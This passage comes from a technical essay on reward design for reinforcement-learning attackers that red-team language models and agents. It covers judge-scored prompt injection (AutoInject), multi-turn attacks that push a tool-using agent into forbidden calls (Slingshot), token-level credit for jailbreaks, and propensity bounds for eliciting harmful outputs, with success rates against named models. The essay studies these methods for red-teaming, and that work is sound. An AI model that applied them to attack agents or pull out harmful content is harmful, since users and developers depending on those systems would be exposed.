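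The judge's score is part of the attacker's reward, and the judge also helps choose the reference suffix, which AutoInject can put in the attacker's prompt as an example to build on. Without training, the judge can affect the attacker only through the prompt, and it added just two points. Most of its benefit on GPT-5-nano therefore seems to come through the reward.

### Why a small γ still has full effect

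Suppose every suffix in a group fails and the target's performance on the user's task is the same each time. The security and utility terms then add up to the same constant *c* for every attempt, and the reward of attempt *i* is *c* + γ*p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is its preference score. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes *c*, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which is γ times the standard deviation of the preferences:

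advantage = γ(*p*ᵢ − mean of *p*) / (γ × standard deviation of *p*) = (*p*ᵢ − mean of *p*) / standard deviation of *p*

The weight γ cancels. Four attempts with preferences of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 show this, with *c* set to zero:

| Preference | Reward at γ = 0.8 | Reward at γ = 0.1 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.04 | −1.41 |
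| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 |

Any other positive γ gives the same advantages, unless it is so tiny that the small constant that implementations add to the denominator matters. The γ schedule therefore doesn't change the update in the groups for which Chen and colleagues introduced the preference score. In those groups, effectively all that matters is whether γ is positive or zero, and only the experiment without the judge tests the zero case.

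Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how confident the judge is. Preferences of 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.50 also give advantages of 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0, although the judge can barely distinguish these suffixes. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two attempts, this division leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

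The schedule does leave the judge little influence once a group contains a success. If the third suffix in the example succeeds and γ is 0.1, its reward rises to 0.74 and its advantage to 1.73, while the other three get advantages of about −0.55, −0.59 and −0.59. But against a strong target, most groups late in a run may still contain no success, and in those groups the judge has as much influence at γ = 0.1 as it had at 0.8.

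Utility, which a program verifies, can also break the tie between failed attempts, but it may favour the most harmless ones. A suffix that the target ignores will usually leave the user's task intact and earn 0.3. One that distracts the target without making it carry out the injected task may earn nothing, even if it came closer to working. With γ at 0.1, the preference score can't make up the difference.

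A designer who wants γ to have an effect can change the normalization. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used implementation, describes a setting that skips the division by the standard deviation and notes that the size of the update then depends directly on the scale of the rewards. With this setting, the advantages in the example would be 0.08, 0, −0.08 and 0 at γ = 0.8, and one eighth as large at γ = 0.1. *GDPO* (2026) instead normalizes each reward separately before adding them up. If the designer applies the weights after that step, γ limits how much the preference term can contribute.

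### What happened when someone varied the weight

Nobody seems to have run AutoInject with different values of γ, but Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the same effect on another task. He trained small Qwen models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores where an agent earns a reward only for finishing the task. He added a small reward for correctly predicting the agent's next observation, scored by a program rather than a judge.

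With the usual normalization, this extra reward ruined the training. In groups where every attempt failed, it was the main source of variation in reward, and GRPO scaled that variation up to full size by dividing by the standard deviation. The agents learned to stay in situations they could predict perfectly and stopped finishing tasks. Wang tried weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and each gave a final success rate of 1% or lower, compared with 49.5% without the extra reward. The largest advantages were about the same size across this tenfold range. When he removed only the division by the standard deviation, success recovered to 51.6%. But a run with neither the division nor the extra reward reached 52.6%, so the extra reward had not helped.

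AutoInject is less at risk of such a collapse. Each run lasts only about 32 groups, starts from a fresh model and has a strong penalty for moving away from that model, whereas Wang's agents took between 30 and 135 larger training steps to reach zero. His study is also a preprint by one researcher, and many of its comparisons use a single seed. But it confirms that reducing the weight of an extra reward does not necessarily make it safer.

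Normalization is a bigger problem if the extra reward is noisy, as a judge's scores are likely to be. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies noise when scores are close together and unreliable. This division makes little difference when rewards are sparse and exact, so adding a judge makes this step of GRPO riskier.

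Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) saw the consequences in image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, they found that a scoring model often gave nearly identical scores to similar images. Normalization inflated the tiny gaps, and the generator drifted towards unnaturally dark pictures while its score kept rising. They instead compared every image in a group with every other one and used each image's share of wins as its reward. They argue that a model can pick the better of two similar images more reliably than it can score each one accurately. This argument also supports AutoInject's use of comparisons over the absolute scores that Slingshot, the next method, uses. But rewarding shares of wins spreads out the rewards in a group even when its members are almost equally good. For eight equally hopeless injections, the ranking would be mostly noise, and the attacker would still get a full-size update.

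It is still unclear why AutoInject's judge helped. The judge may recognize better suffixes, or any variation in the rewards may help by keeping the attacker from repeating the same failures. In one of Wang's runs, replacing the prediction score with random noise cut success to 23.4%, which suggests that variation alone is not enough, at least on that task. For AutoInject, the simplest test would be to shuffle the preference scores within each group and train again. If success against GPT-5-nano stayed near 37%, the judge's preferences would not explain the improvement.

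### How a suffix becomes the reference

AutoInject stores the reference suffix and the reward it originally received, and replaces both when a later suffix receives a higher reward. Chen and colleagues call the result a "dense, monotone signal". The signal is dense because nearly every attempt gets a different score, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better chance of success.

Until a suffix succeeds, the verifier gives every suffix the same score. If utility is also equal, only the judge's comparison determines which suffix becomes the reference. The judge sees neither the target's responses nor the verifier's results, and its instructions are to prefer suffixes that look more sophisticated and less likely to trigger a filter. Chen and colleagues describe the feedback as learned, but the judge is GPT-4o-mini, an off-the-shelf model that is not trained during the run. If it favors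 a kind of suffix that this target always resists, repeated failures will not change that preference.

The replacement rule can also make the reference worse by the judge's own scores. Suppose the first suffix gets a preference of 0.3 against the empty reference that every run starts with, and the second gets 0.4 against the first. A preference of 0.4 means the second is probably no improvement, but its reward of 0.8 × 0.4 is higher than the stored reward of 0.8 × 0.3, so it becomes the reference.

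The falling γ can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the first suffix fails, leaves the user's task intact and gets a preference of 0.95. Its stored reward is 0.3 + 0.76 = 1.06. After 26 queries, γ is 0.5, so another failure can earn at most 0.8 and can never replace the first suffix, however highly the judge rates it. Late in the run, when γ is 0.1, even a confirmed success earns at most 0.8 if the attack disrupts the user's task, so it cannot replace the first suffix either. The attacker would then keep using a failed suffix as its reference after finding one that works.

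A reference that never changes also makes the comparisons less useful. If the judge prefers almost every new suffix to it, the preference scores will cluster just below 1, and normalization will magnify the small differences between them. These problems follow from the algorithm as Chen and colleagues published it, but their code may handle some of these cases differently. They do not report how often references changed or got stuck.

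### What a wrong preference costs

Only AgentDojo's programs determine whether an attack succeeded, which *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives as a reason for choosing the benchmark. The judge's mistakes therefore cannot turn a failed attack into a reported success, and they do not inflate the 58% against Gemini-2.5-flash, even though a judge helped produce that result. This is an advantage over PISmith's main benchmarks, where a language model determined which attacks had worked.

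A wrong preference from the judge mainly wastes queries, but a run has only 260 of them, so it may end without finding a failure that the attacker could have found. AutoInject's successful runs are therefore much better evidence about whether a model can be attacked than its unsuccessful ones. It found nothing on about 88% of pairs against GPT-5-nano, while PISmith's attacker succeeded on 24% of its attempts against the same model, though on a different selection of AgentDojo cases.

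The judge may also affect which failures the attacker finds. An injection that looks unsophisticated because it is plainly worded will tend to get a low preference, and training will make the attacker less likely to write it before it has had many chances to work. The examples in the attacker's prompt probably have a similar influence. Chen and colleagues asked another language model to write these examples and filled the prompt with nonsense strings. One family of nonsense suffixes kept appearing in training, and they suspect it came from the examples. The best of these suffixes broke 70 of the 949 pairs on Gemini-2.5-flash and two on GPT-5-nano.

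GPT-Red's attacker can learn to ignore a judge that is usually wrong, because the judges' comments do not count towards its reward. AutoInject's attacker cannot do this when every attempt in a group fails, because the judge's judgment is then often the only reason the rewards differ.

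## Slingshot: a judge's partial credit added to a verified success

A judge can also score attempts individually, and the designer can add that score to the verifier's result. Slingshot, a method from February 2026, does this to train an attacker that talks to an agent with tools. On a set of hard tasks, training raised the attacker's success rate from 1.7% to 67.0%. A version without the judge's score still reached 58.5%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the score. But the untrained attacker already sometimes succeeded on the training tasks, which made partial credit less necessary.

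### A conversation with a verified result

Slingshot's attacker has no tools. It chats with a target that does, such as an agent that manages a company's files and messages, and tries to make the target carry out a forbidden action. This differs from prompt injection because the attacker speaks as the user instead of planting text in a document. The tasks run in AgentDojo's environment. The success term is 1 if the environment's record shows exactly the tool call the task specifies. In the main setting, the attacker can send up to three messages.

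The reward for a conversation is

reward = (success + judge's score) × quitting factor × refusal factor × gibberish factor

Each factor is 1 unless something triggers it:

| Trigger | Factor | How the system detects it |
|---|---|---|
| The target ends the conversation | 0.4 | The target has to call a tool to do this |
| The target explicitly refuses | 0.5 | The judge reads the conversation |
| The attacker writes gibberish | 0.2 to 0.1, depending on severity | Five simple checks in code |

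The judge therefore affects the reward through both its score and its decision about refusals. If the designer sets the score to 0, every failed attempt earns 0, because the factors multiply 0. The judge can then reduce the reward for a confirmed failure of the target, but it can't add reward when the verifier found no failure.

### What the judge rates

The judge is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is also the target model. It reads the whole conversation, the action the attacker was trying to cause, and the verifier's result. It then writes a sentence or two of analysis and scores the quality of the attempt from 0 to 5. The reward uses a number between 0 and 1, presumably the score divided by 5.

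This judge has more information than AutoInject's, but it is instructed to grade the attacker's understanding, strategy and execution, including whether the attacker stayed focused on the goal, rather than how close the attempt came to working. Under these instructions, a failed attack can deserve a high mark because the target was good at defending, and a successful one can deserve a low mark because the target made a mistake or the attacker was lucky.

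A red team's job is to find the target's mistakes, so if a clumsy message causes a forbidden tool call, the developer still needs to know. A mark for skill might still help training if skilful attempts are more likely to succeed later. Slingshot does not report how well the marks predict later success. One test would be to run each of a set of failed messages with high and low marks against the target many more times, then compare the success rates of the two groups.

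The attackers converged on short, command-like messages of about 70 tokens rather than elaborate persuasion. Training with a single message reached a peak success rate of 73.1%, close to the 77.4% reached with up to three. The judge's instructions mention persuasion technique, but they also include an example in which a direct approach earns 4 out of 5, so the judge may not have discouraged command-like messages.

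The developers added the gibberish checks because incoherent text might confuse the judge or the target. The checks look for signs such as repeated characters, repeated phrases and text that compresses unusually well. Without the penalty for gibberish, the attacker often used all 1,024 of its allowed tokens, mostly by repeating its demand. The published result concerns length, so it is unclear whether the repetition also raised the judge's scores.

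### When a failure can earn more than a success

Without any penalties, a success always earns at least as much as a failure. The lowest reward for a success is 1 + 0 = 1, and the highest for a failure is 0 + 1 = 1. The refusal factor removes this guarantee. These four made-up attempts show how:

| Result | Judge's score | Refusal flagged? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.9 | No | 0.90 |
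| Failure | 0.9 | Yes | 0.45 |
| Success | 0.2 | Yes | (1 + 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.60 |
| Success | 0.2 | No | 1.20 |

The coherent failure in the first row earns 0.9, while the confirmed success in the third row earns 0.6. Slingshot trains with CISPO, a relative of GRPO. If these four attempts formed a group and the baseline were the group's average, as in GRPO, about 0.79, training would make the failure more likely and the success less likely.

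This follows from the formula, but the developers do not report that it happened, and two conditions limit how often it can. The target has to refuse at some point and still carry out the action, which is mainly possible when the attacker has several messages. The failed attempt also has to avoid a refusal, and most failures on these tasks included one. But the judge is instructed not to count it as a refusal when the target is confused or says that the action is impossible, so a well-written message that merely confuses the target can earn more than one that overcomes a refusal.

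Penalizing refusals may be justified, since an attack that provokes one is easier to notice. To keep that penalty, a designer could multiply the judge's score by 0.1, so that a failure would receive at most 0.1 and a success with a refusal at least 0.5. But under GRPO's usual normalization, this would not weaken the judge's influence in groups where every attempt fails, for the same reason that AutoInject's γ has no effect there.

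### Results with and without the judge's score

The test used 41 tasks that the attacker had not trained on, with 100 attempts at each. The untrained attacker in this comparison had the same instructions as the trained one, including advice on strategy.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained without the judge's score | Full Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR@1 | 1.7% | 58.5% | 67.0% |
| ASR@10 | 15.0% | 63.6% | 80.4% |
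| Attempts with a refusal | 66.8% | 14.9% | 10.0% |
| Average attempts to a first success, on tasks with any success | 52.3 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

Training without the score accounts for 56.8 of the 65.3 points that full Slingshot gained, or 87%. The score's apparent contribution is 8.5 points.

The difference in ASR@10 is about twice as large. Together, the figures imply that full Slingshot succeeded on about 33 of the 41 tasks, nearly always within a few attempts, and never on the other eight. A task with one success in 100 attempts would have pushed the average number of attempts well above 1.3. The version without the score seems to have succeeded reliably on about 26 tasks and only once on another, and that one task would explain most of the rise to 4.8 attempts. The judge's score may have helped the attacker succeed on more tasks, which matters to a red team looking for many different failures.

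That is still a difference of only about seven tasks, and it may have other causes. According to the appendix, the full version was trained with up to three messages per conversation, and the version without the score with only one. In the developers' separate comparison, peak success was 4.3 points higher with three messages, about half of the 8.5-point gap. They argue that this difference in training does not affect the interpretation because the two settings performed similarly. The paper is also inconsistent about which attacker scored 67.0%, since the same figure appears in results attributed to an attacker trained with one message.

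Luck in training is another possible cause. The 95% confidence interval for the 67.0% is 55.1% to 77.2%, but the developers calculated it by resampling the 41 tasks, which does not capture variation between training runs. They mention several independent runs when describing the attacks, but the comparison appears to use one run of each version. Three or more runs of each, all with the same number of messages, would give a much better estimate of what the score adds.

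Both versions improved quickly at first, but the version without the score levelled off earlier. If the score mainly helped the attacker find its first successes, the gap should have been largest at the beginning. The score may have helped later, with the tasks that remained hard. It could also have helped in groups where every attempt succeeded, because the judge's marks can still differ there. The developers could separate these explanations by applying the score only to failures in one run and only to successes in another.

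There is little sign that the judge's score taught the attacker to write polished messages that avoid refusals but achieve nothing. At least 23% of full Slingshot's attempts failed without a refusal, compared with at least 27% for the version without the score. An attacker that had learned to raise its score without succeeding would probably have more of these failures.

### Why successes were common enough to learn from

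Slingshot is called a "cold-start" method because it learns without demonstrations, but its attacker could already succeed sometimes on the training tasks before training. The untrained attacker made 100 attempts at each candidate task, and the results were used to sort the tasks. The 70 training tasks were those on which it succeeded between 6% and 20% of the time and more than half of the failures contained an explicit refusal.

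With 16 attempts per group, the formula gives 63% informative groups at a success rate of 6%, and 97% at a success rate of 20%. If the attacker began training at similar rates, most groups were informative from the first step, and the verifier alone provided plenty to learn from. This may be why the attacker did so well without the judge's score.

Slingshot also trained against an easier version of the target. Both versions used the same model, but the easier one was instructed to be helpful and use common sense, while the stricter one was warned to treat every message as potentially malicious. Slingshot's batch sizes suggest that, unlike RL-Hammer, it kept the two kinds of target in separate groups. If so, the easier one would still have produced some rewards when the stricter one resisted every attack.

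The ablation left both of these aids in place, so it shows only that the attacker could manage without the judge's score on tasks where it already sometimes succeeded. It does not show what would happen on tasks where the attacker never succeeded. The test tasks do not show this either, because the untrained attacker succeeded on each of them at least once in 100 attempts. A more informative experiment would remove the easier target, train on tasks with no successes in 100 attempts, and compare results with and without the judge's score.

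Training ran for 460 steps of 256 attempts each, about 118,000 attempts in total, and took 39 hours on four GPUs. That is little enough compute that most research groups should be able to repeat the training under harder conditions.

### Trying the attacker on other models

The developers also ran the trained attacker against models it had not trained against. They compared it with the untrained attacker under two sets of instructions, one that gave advice on strategy and one that only stated the goal.

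| Target | Untrained, plain instructions | Untrained, with strategy advice | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0% | 8.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Slingshot's trained attacker succeeded 56.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but an untrained attacker with plain instructions already succeeded 40.7% of the time. The result for Meta-SecAlign-8B also needs a caveat, because Slingshot's attacker speaks as the user and the model's defence works by separating the user's instructions from untrusted data. The developers ran the model without that separation.

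Training made the attacker worse against GPT-5-nano. Its ASR@10 was 3.1%, while the untrained attacker with strategy advice had 15.4%. Further training against GPT-5-nano would therefore find more successes at first if it started from the untrained model. In Yin and colleagues' sequences, training on the right weaker target had the opposite effect.

The developers did not test the version without the judge's score against other models, so these results do not show whether the score affected transfer. The score should help more against other models than against the original target if it mainly rewards skills that work on many targets, and less if it rewards messages that suit this judge, which is also the original target.

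### Credit for individual tokens

Slingshot's judge gives one score to a whole conversation. A finer-grained reward could show the attacker which parts of a message helped. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, designed one for jailbreaks. Their attacker has two parts: one chooses an approach for the next message, such as a role to play, and the other writes the message token by token. As in Active Attacks, the harm score is the probability that a text is unsafe according to the classifier LlamaGuard. For the part that writes the message, the gain from a turn is

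gain = harm of the target's response − harm of the attacker's message + similarity between the message and the chosen approach

The second term encourages messages that look harmless, and the third keeps the writer from ignoring the chosen approach. To work out how much one token contributed, the method blanks it out and calculates the gain again:

credit for a token = gain with the token − gain without it

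Two words may each make a message look harmful, so removing only one can leave the score almost unchanged. Belaire and colleagues therefore also blank out pairs of tokens and average the results. Trying every pair would take too long, so they pair only the tokens that receive the most attention in LlamaGuard.

In this second calculation, LlamaGuard rescores the original response as if it had followed the message with the token missing. The credit therefore measures how much the token affects the classifier's score for the original conversation. Because the target does not answer the altered message, we don't know whether it would have refused without that token.

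Suppose LlamaGuard scores a response at 0.8 and the attacker's message at 0.3. With one token blanked out, the scores fall to 0.7 and 0.1. If the similarity term stays the same, the gain is 0.1 higher without the token, so the token gets a credit of −0.1. Training will discourage the token even if it persuaded the target to answer.

By its own measure, the full method got a harmful response within five turns in 62.5% of cases against Llama-3.1-8B and 41.0% against GPT-5.4-mini when the target could see the whole conversation. The best competing method reached 41.0% and 20.0%. Crediting pairs of tokens also worked better in training than crediting single tokens or dividing the reward by a fixed rule. But having a separate choice of approach mattered a great deal too. Without it, training only the part that writes the messages gave 31.2% on a test where the full method reached 75.2%.

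No program confirms any part of this reward. LlamaGuard supplies the harm scores and determines which tokens the method examines, and a model also decides whether an attack succeeded. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a well-defined harm score, which other kinds of task may not have. They leave to future work tool-using agents, whose results a program could check.

They also tried different classifiers during training. The success rate was about 75% with both sizes of LlamaGuard 3 they tried, 69.4% with LlamaGuard 2 and 62.2% with ShieldGemma, a classifier from another family. They conclude that a stronger classifier produces a stronger attacker. But if the model that decided success in these tests resembles LlamaGuard 3, an attacker trained with LlamaGuard 3 would have an advantage even if it caused no more harm. People could settle this by labelling a sample of responses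 from each attacker without knowing which classifier trained it.

More recent work on multi-turn jailbreaks also defines success by a score. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) rewards each turn separately and counts the attack as successful once a turn's reward passes 0.9. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) counts an attack as successful when a harmfulness score reaches a threshold. A scoring error can therefore create a success in these designs, whereas Slingshot's judge can only give credit to an attempt that the verifier still records as a failure.

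Token-level credit could come from a verifier instead. The trainers would remove one token at a time from a successful message, run the target again, and check whether the forbidden action still happened. This would show which tokens the success depended on, but a 70-token message would need at least 70 extra runs, and more if the target's behaviour varied between runs. Altered versions of a failed message would nearly always fail too, so every token would get zero credit, as every step did in the star-graph experiment.

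## Propensity bounds: rewarding a higher probability of the failure

A target may resist two inputs every time yet be much closer to failing on one of them. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so anyone who can read those probabilities can calculate how likely a failing reply was, even if the target never wrote it. In 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, built a reward on this idea, called the *propensity bound*. The probabilities are measurements, like the distance between two cars in a simulated near miss, but a judge usually still decides which replies count as failures. In an independent test, the bound gave the best results when an attacker trained on eight requests at once, but almost always failed when the attacker trained on one.

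### Two inputs that look the same

Suppose the email agent has a one-in-a-million chance of sending the private file when it reads injection A, and a one-in-10,000 chance when it reads injection B. A red team runs each injection 100 times. The chance of seeing at least one failure is about 0.01% for A and 1% for B, so the red team will nearly always see no failures from either. It would need about 30,000 runs of B to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

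The natural logarithms of the two probabilities are −13.8 and −9.2. They differ by 4.6, which is the logarithm of 100. An attacker rewarded with the log-probability of failure would therefore learn to prefer B long before either injection worked.

This log-probability is easy to calculate if only one exact text counts as a failure. It is the sum of the log-probabilities of the text's tokens, which the target can compute even for a text it did not write. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained an attacker to raise the log-probability of a given response. But most failures can take many forms. The email agent might send the file silently, explain itself first, or summarize the inbox before sending it. Nobody can list all the failing outputs and add up their probabilities.

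### Deriving the bound

Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the target writes output *y* after input *x*. The chance of failure is the sum of these probabilities over all failing outputs:

P(failure | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*)

Now choose another distribution, *q*(*y* | *x*), that produces only failing outputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q* leaves the sum unchanged and turns it into an average over samples from *q*:

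P(failure | *x*) = Σ *q*(*y* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*) / *q*(*y* | *x*) = E_q[*p*(*y* | *x*) / *q*(*y* | *x*)]

The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Hence:

log P(failure | *x*) ≥ E_q[log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *q*(*y* | *x*)]

If *q* misses some of the failing outputs, the average in the second line is smaller than the true probability, so the inequality still holds.

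To estimate the right-hand side, the trainers sample many failing outputs from *q*, subtract each output's log-probability under *q* from its log-probability under the target, and average the results, so the target itself never has to fail. Training on one given response is a special case in which *q* always produces that response, so log *q* is 0 and the bound is the response's log-probability under the target.

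### How loose the bound can be

The gap between the bound and the true log-probability of failure is the KL divergence from *q* to the distribution of the target's outputs when it fails. The gap is zero if *q* matches that distribution exactly. If the match is poor, the bound can rank one input above another that is more likely to cause the failure.

Suppose only two outputs count as failures: the agent sends the file silently, or it sends the file and tells the user. Let *q* produce each half the time.

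| Injection | Probability of sending silently | Probability of sending and telling | True log-probability of failure | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | −13.8 | −14.0 |
| B | almost 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ | −9.2 | −15.4 |

B is 100 times as likely to cause a failure, but its bound is lower because half of *q*'s samples fail in the second way, which the target would almost never do. If *q* sent the file silently 99% of the time after B, the bound for B would be −9.3. It therefore helps if *q* also reads the input and responds to it much as the target would.

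The inequality also holds only on average. With the half-and-half *q*, a single sample for B gives either −8.5 or −22.3, and −8.5 is above the true value of −9.2. Rewards based on one sample per input can be very noisy even when the bound is good.

The bound should suit short failures better than long ones, because a good match is harder over more tokens. Each additional token adds a term that is zero or negative on average. If the average is −0.1 per token, a 30-token tool call loses 3 units and a 500-token answer loses 50. Fifty units correspond to a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, so the bound for the long answer could be extremely low even if the target often fails in its own words.

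### Transluce's investigators

In *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, Transluce used reinforcement learning to train attackers, which it calls *investigators*, to write realistic prompts that bring out a behaviour described in ordinary language. The targets were open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. According to the summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the investigators found previously unknown behaviours, including encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts.

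A developer wants to know whether a normal user could stumble on the behaviour, not whether a forbidden answer can be obtained by any means, so a strange prompt that no user would write is of little use. A judge model has to verify the failure by reading the reply, because there is no tool call for a program to look for.

In September 2025, Transluce used investigators to seek detailed instructions for making dangerous substances, and trained them on 48 requests together. Burzyński and colleagues later drew on both projects when they compared propensity bounds with their own sequence of weakened targets. They also described the reward in full.

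### How the judge's score enters the reward

The derivation assumed that *q* produces only failures. In practice *q* is a modified version of the target that fails readily but not always. Transluce's September project wrote the start of the target's reasoning, so that the target continued in the desired direction. Burzyński and colleagues used the copy of the target that they had fine-tuned to stop refusing, which was also the first step of their sequence.

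Because some samples from *q* are not failures, a judge scores each one, and the reward for a prompt *x* with a sampled response *y* is

reward = λ*S*(*x*, *y*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *q*(*y* | *x*)

Here *S* is the judge's score and λ is its weight. Burzyński and colleagues shifted the usual 0-to-100 score so that *S* runs from −100 for a useless response to 0 for one that meets every criterion. By the same argument, the average reward is a lower bound on the logarithm of the target's average value of *e*^(λ*S*). In that average, a perfect response counts as 1 and a response with any flaw counts as almost 0.

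In the formula, λ sets how much the judge's score counts relative to the response's log-probability. The judge's rubric had six content criteria, each worth about 17 points. With λ at 1.1, meeting one more criterion raises the reward by about 18.7, as much as making the response 130 million times likelier under the target. A single yes or no from the judge can therefore outweigh a very large difference in log-probability, even though the log-probabilities are exact.

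Transluce later added a version that also samples one response from the unmodified target. For that response, the target itself serves as *q*, so the two log-probabilities cancel and only λ*S* is left. The reward is the larger of the two responses' results, minus log 2 to correct for taking the larger. If the same log 2 is subtracted for every attempt in a group, it has no effect under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean. The modified model's responses are meant to guide the attacker early in training, until it starts to succeed and the unmodified target's failures can guide it instead.

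### One request or eight

Burzyński and colleagues trained each attacker against the original target with the combined version of the bound. When one attacker trained on eight requests, it did better than either direct training or the sequence of weakened targets. These are the average single-attempt success rates on 39 requests it had not trained on:

| Training method | gemma-4-31b-it | gpt-oss-120b |
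|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Sequence of weakened targets | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |

Each figure averages three training runs. Training on the bound beat direct training by a large margin on gemma, where direct training rarely got started and partial credit should matter most. On gpt-oss-120b, direct training worked, and the bound added only about six points.

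Training on a single request gave a very different result. The sequence of weakened targets had some success in all 12 settings. The published averages imply that, of the 36 runs trained with the bound, one succeeded on 29% of its attempts, three succeeded exactly once in 256 attempts, and 32 never succeeded.

Many of the failed attackers made progress on the judge's criteria. For three of the four requests to gpt-oss-120b, between 42% and 74% of responses met at least half of the six criteria, while roughly one in 1,000 or fewer met all of them. An attacker can raise a graded score substantially without getting closer to a full success, so the average score alone could make these runs look close to succeeding.

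The settings also mattered a great deal. Before the main experiment, Burzyński and colleagues tried 17 combinations of λ and version of the bound on a separate request. The combined version succeeded on 20% of attempts with λ at 1.1 and on under 1% with λ at 1.3. The success rate was zero for every other combination, including the combined version with λ at 0.9 and all five runs with the original version. They apparently ran each combination only once, so luck may explain some of this pattern. The chosen λ may also have suited that one request better than the 12 that followed.

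### Attackers that went on refusing

The attacker in these experiments was an ordinary Qwen chat model, which at first often refused to write an attack. Training with the bound on eight requests soon stopped the refusals. With one request, the refusals continued throughout 40 of 48 runs (the 48 include 12 extra runs on gpt-oss-120b), and none of those 40 produced a successful attacker. Burzyński and colleagues found this surprising and tested two explanations on one request to gpt-oss-120b.

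First they fine-tuned the attacker not to refuse before training it, as they had done for direct training. Refusals disappeared, but only one of three runs had any success, at 7.8% of attempts. Then they enlarged the groups from 64 attempts to 256, to match the number of attempts per step in the runs with eight requests. These attackers still refused nearly every time and never succeeded, though two of the three runs lasted only 100 steps instead of the usual 400.

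The reward formula suggests another possible cause. With λ at 1.1, a useless response earns −110 from the judge's score. If the attacker refuses, and the target and its modified copy both give the same harmless reply, the reward is −110, ignoring the log 2. Now suppose a real attack gets a perfect answer from the copy, but one the target is very unlikely to write. That answer might earn 0 from the score and lose 150 on the log-probabilities, for a total of −150. The target's own reply is useless and earns −110. The combined version takes the larger result, so the attack gets the same reward as the refusal. The original version uses only the copy's answer, so the refusal would get the higher reward.

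Raising λ to 1.6 would put the attack ahead in this example, because the refusal would fall to −160 while the attack stayed at −150. But it would not help in a group where every response is useless, because the score term is the same for every attempt and GRPO subtracts it. Values above 1.1 also did worse in the earlier trials on a separate request. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it can't be complete, because the attackers trained on eight requests used the same formula and still learned to stop refusing. Recording how often refusals and real attacks earned the same reward over the first 50 steps would test it.

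### A likelier "Sure" and the right tool call

Chen and colleagues objected to using log-probabilities as partial credit for prompt injection, arguing that making a compliant opening more likely does not necessarily make the right tool call more likely.

The chance of failure through such an opening is the chance of the opening multiplied by the chance that the correct call follows it. Suppose one injection makes the agent begin with "Sure" half the time, but the correct call follows only one in 100 million of those openings. The chance of failure is then 5 × 10⁻⁹. A second injection produces the same opening one time in 1,000, and the correct call follows one in 1,000 of those openings, so the chance is 10⁻⁶. If the reward is for the opening, the first injection scores higher, although the second is 200 times as likely to work.

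This objection applies to rewarding the opening, but a propensity bound scores the whole failing output. If *q* produces only runs in which the agent makes the forbidden call, the bound includes the probability of the call, the address and the file name. The calculation also works for an agent that takes several steps, because the environment responds to a given tool call in the same way whichever model made it. The environment's probabilities therefore cancel in *p*/*q*, leaving only the probabilities of the agent's own text. A program could check every sample from *q*, so no judge would be needed.

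The objection applies again if the trainers shorten the calculation. By default, Transluce's released code for the September project counts the log-probabilities of at most 64 tokens, presumably the first 64. This limits the penalty for long answers, but the result may mostly measure the probability of a compliant opening. It is also no longer a strict lower bound, because the omitted terms are zero or negative on average. Burzyński and colleagues counted every token, and their groups were half the size of Transluce's. Either difference could help explain why the bound did so badly on single requests. They put a single-request run at roughly $50, so repeating a few with the 64-token limit would be a cheap way to test whether the limit helps.

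Neither team's published results establish whether the bound works for tool calls. Burzyński and colleagues tested single replies to single prompts and left agents to future work. For an agent, the hard part would probably be finding a *q* that makes the forbidden call much as the target would, after the same kind of reasoning.

### Who can read the probabilities

To use the bound, trainers need the probability that the target model assigns to a text another model wrote. Anyone can calculate this for an open-weight model. For a closed model, usually only the developer can, because an outside red team typically sees the replies and at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Yin and colleagues' attackers had only black-box access, so they could not have used the bound against the GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI could use it, and already gave GPT-Red log-likelihoods while it revised a draft, though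 these log-likelihoods did not count towards its reward.

The method also requires a modified copy of the target that fails often enough to supply examples, because without them there is nothing to score. One way to modify the target is to write the start of its reply for it, which requires less access than fine-tuning the weights.

The deployed system may also sample tokens differently from the model that trainers used to calculate the failure's probability. Some systems discard very unlikely tokens before choosing the next one. A failure with a calculated probability of one in a million might be impossible in the product if it depends on a token that the system always discards.

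### When the judge accepts the wrong replies

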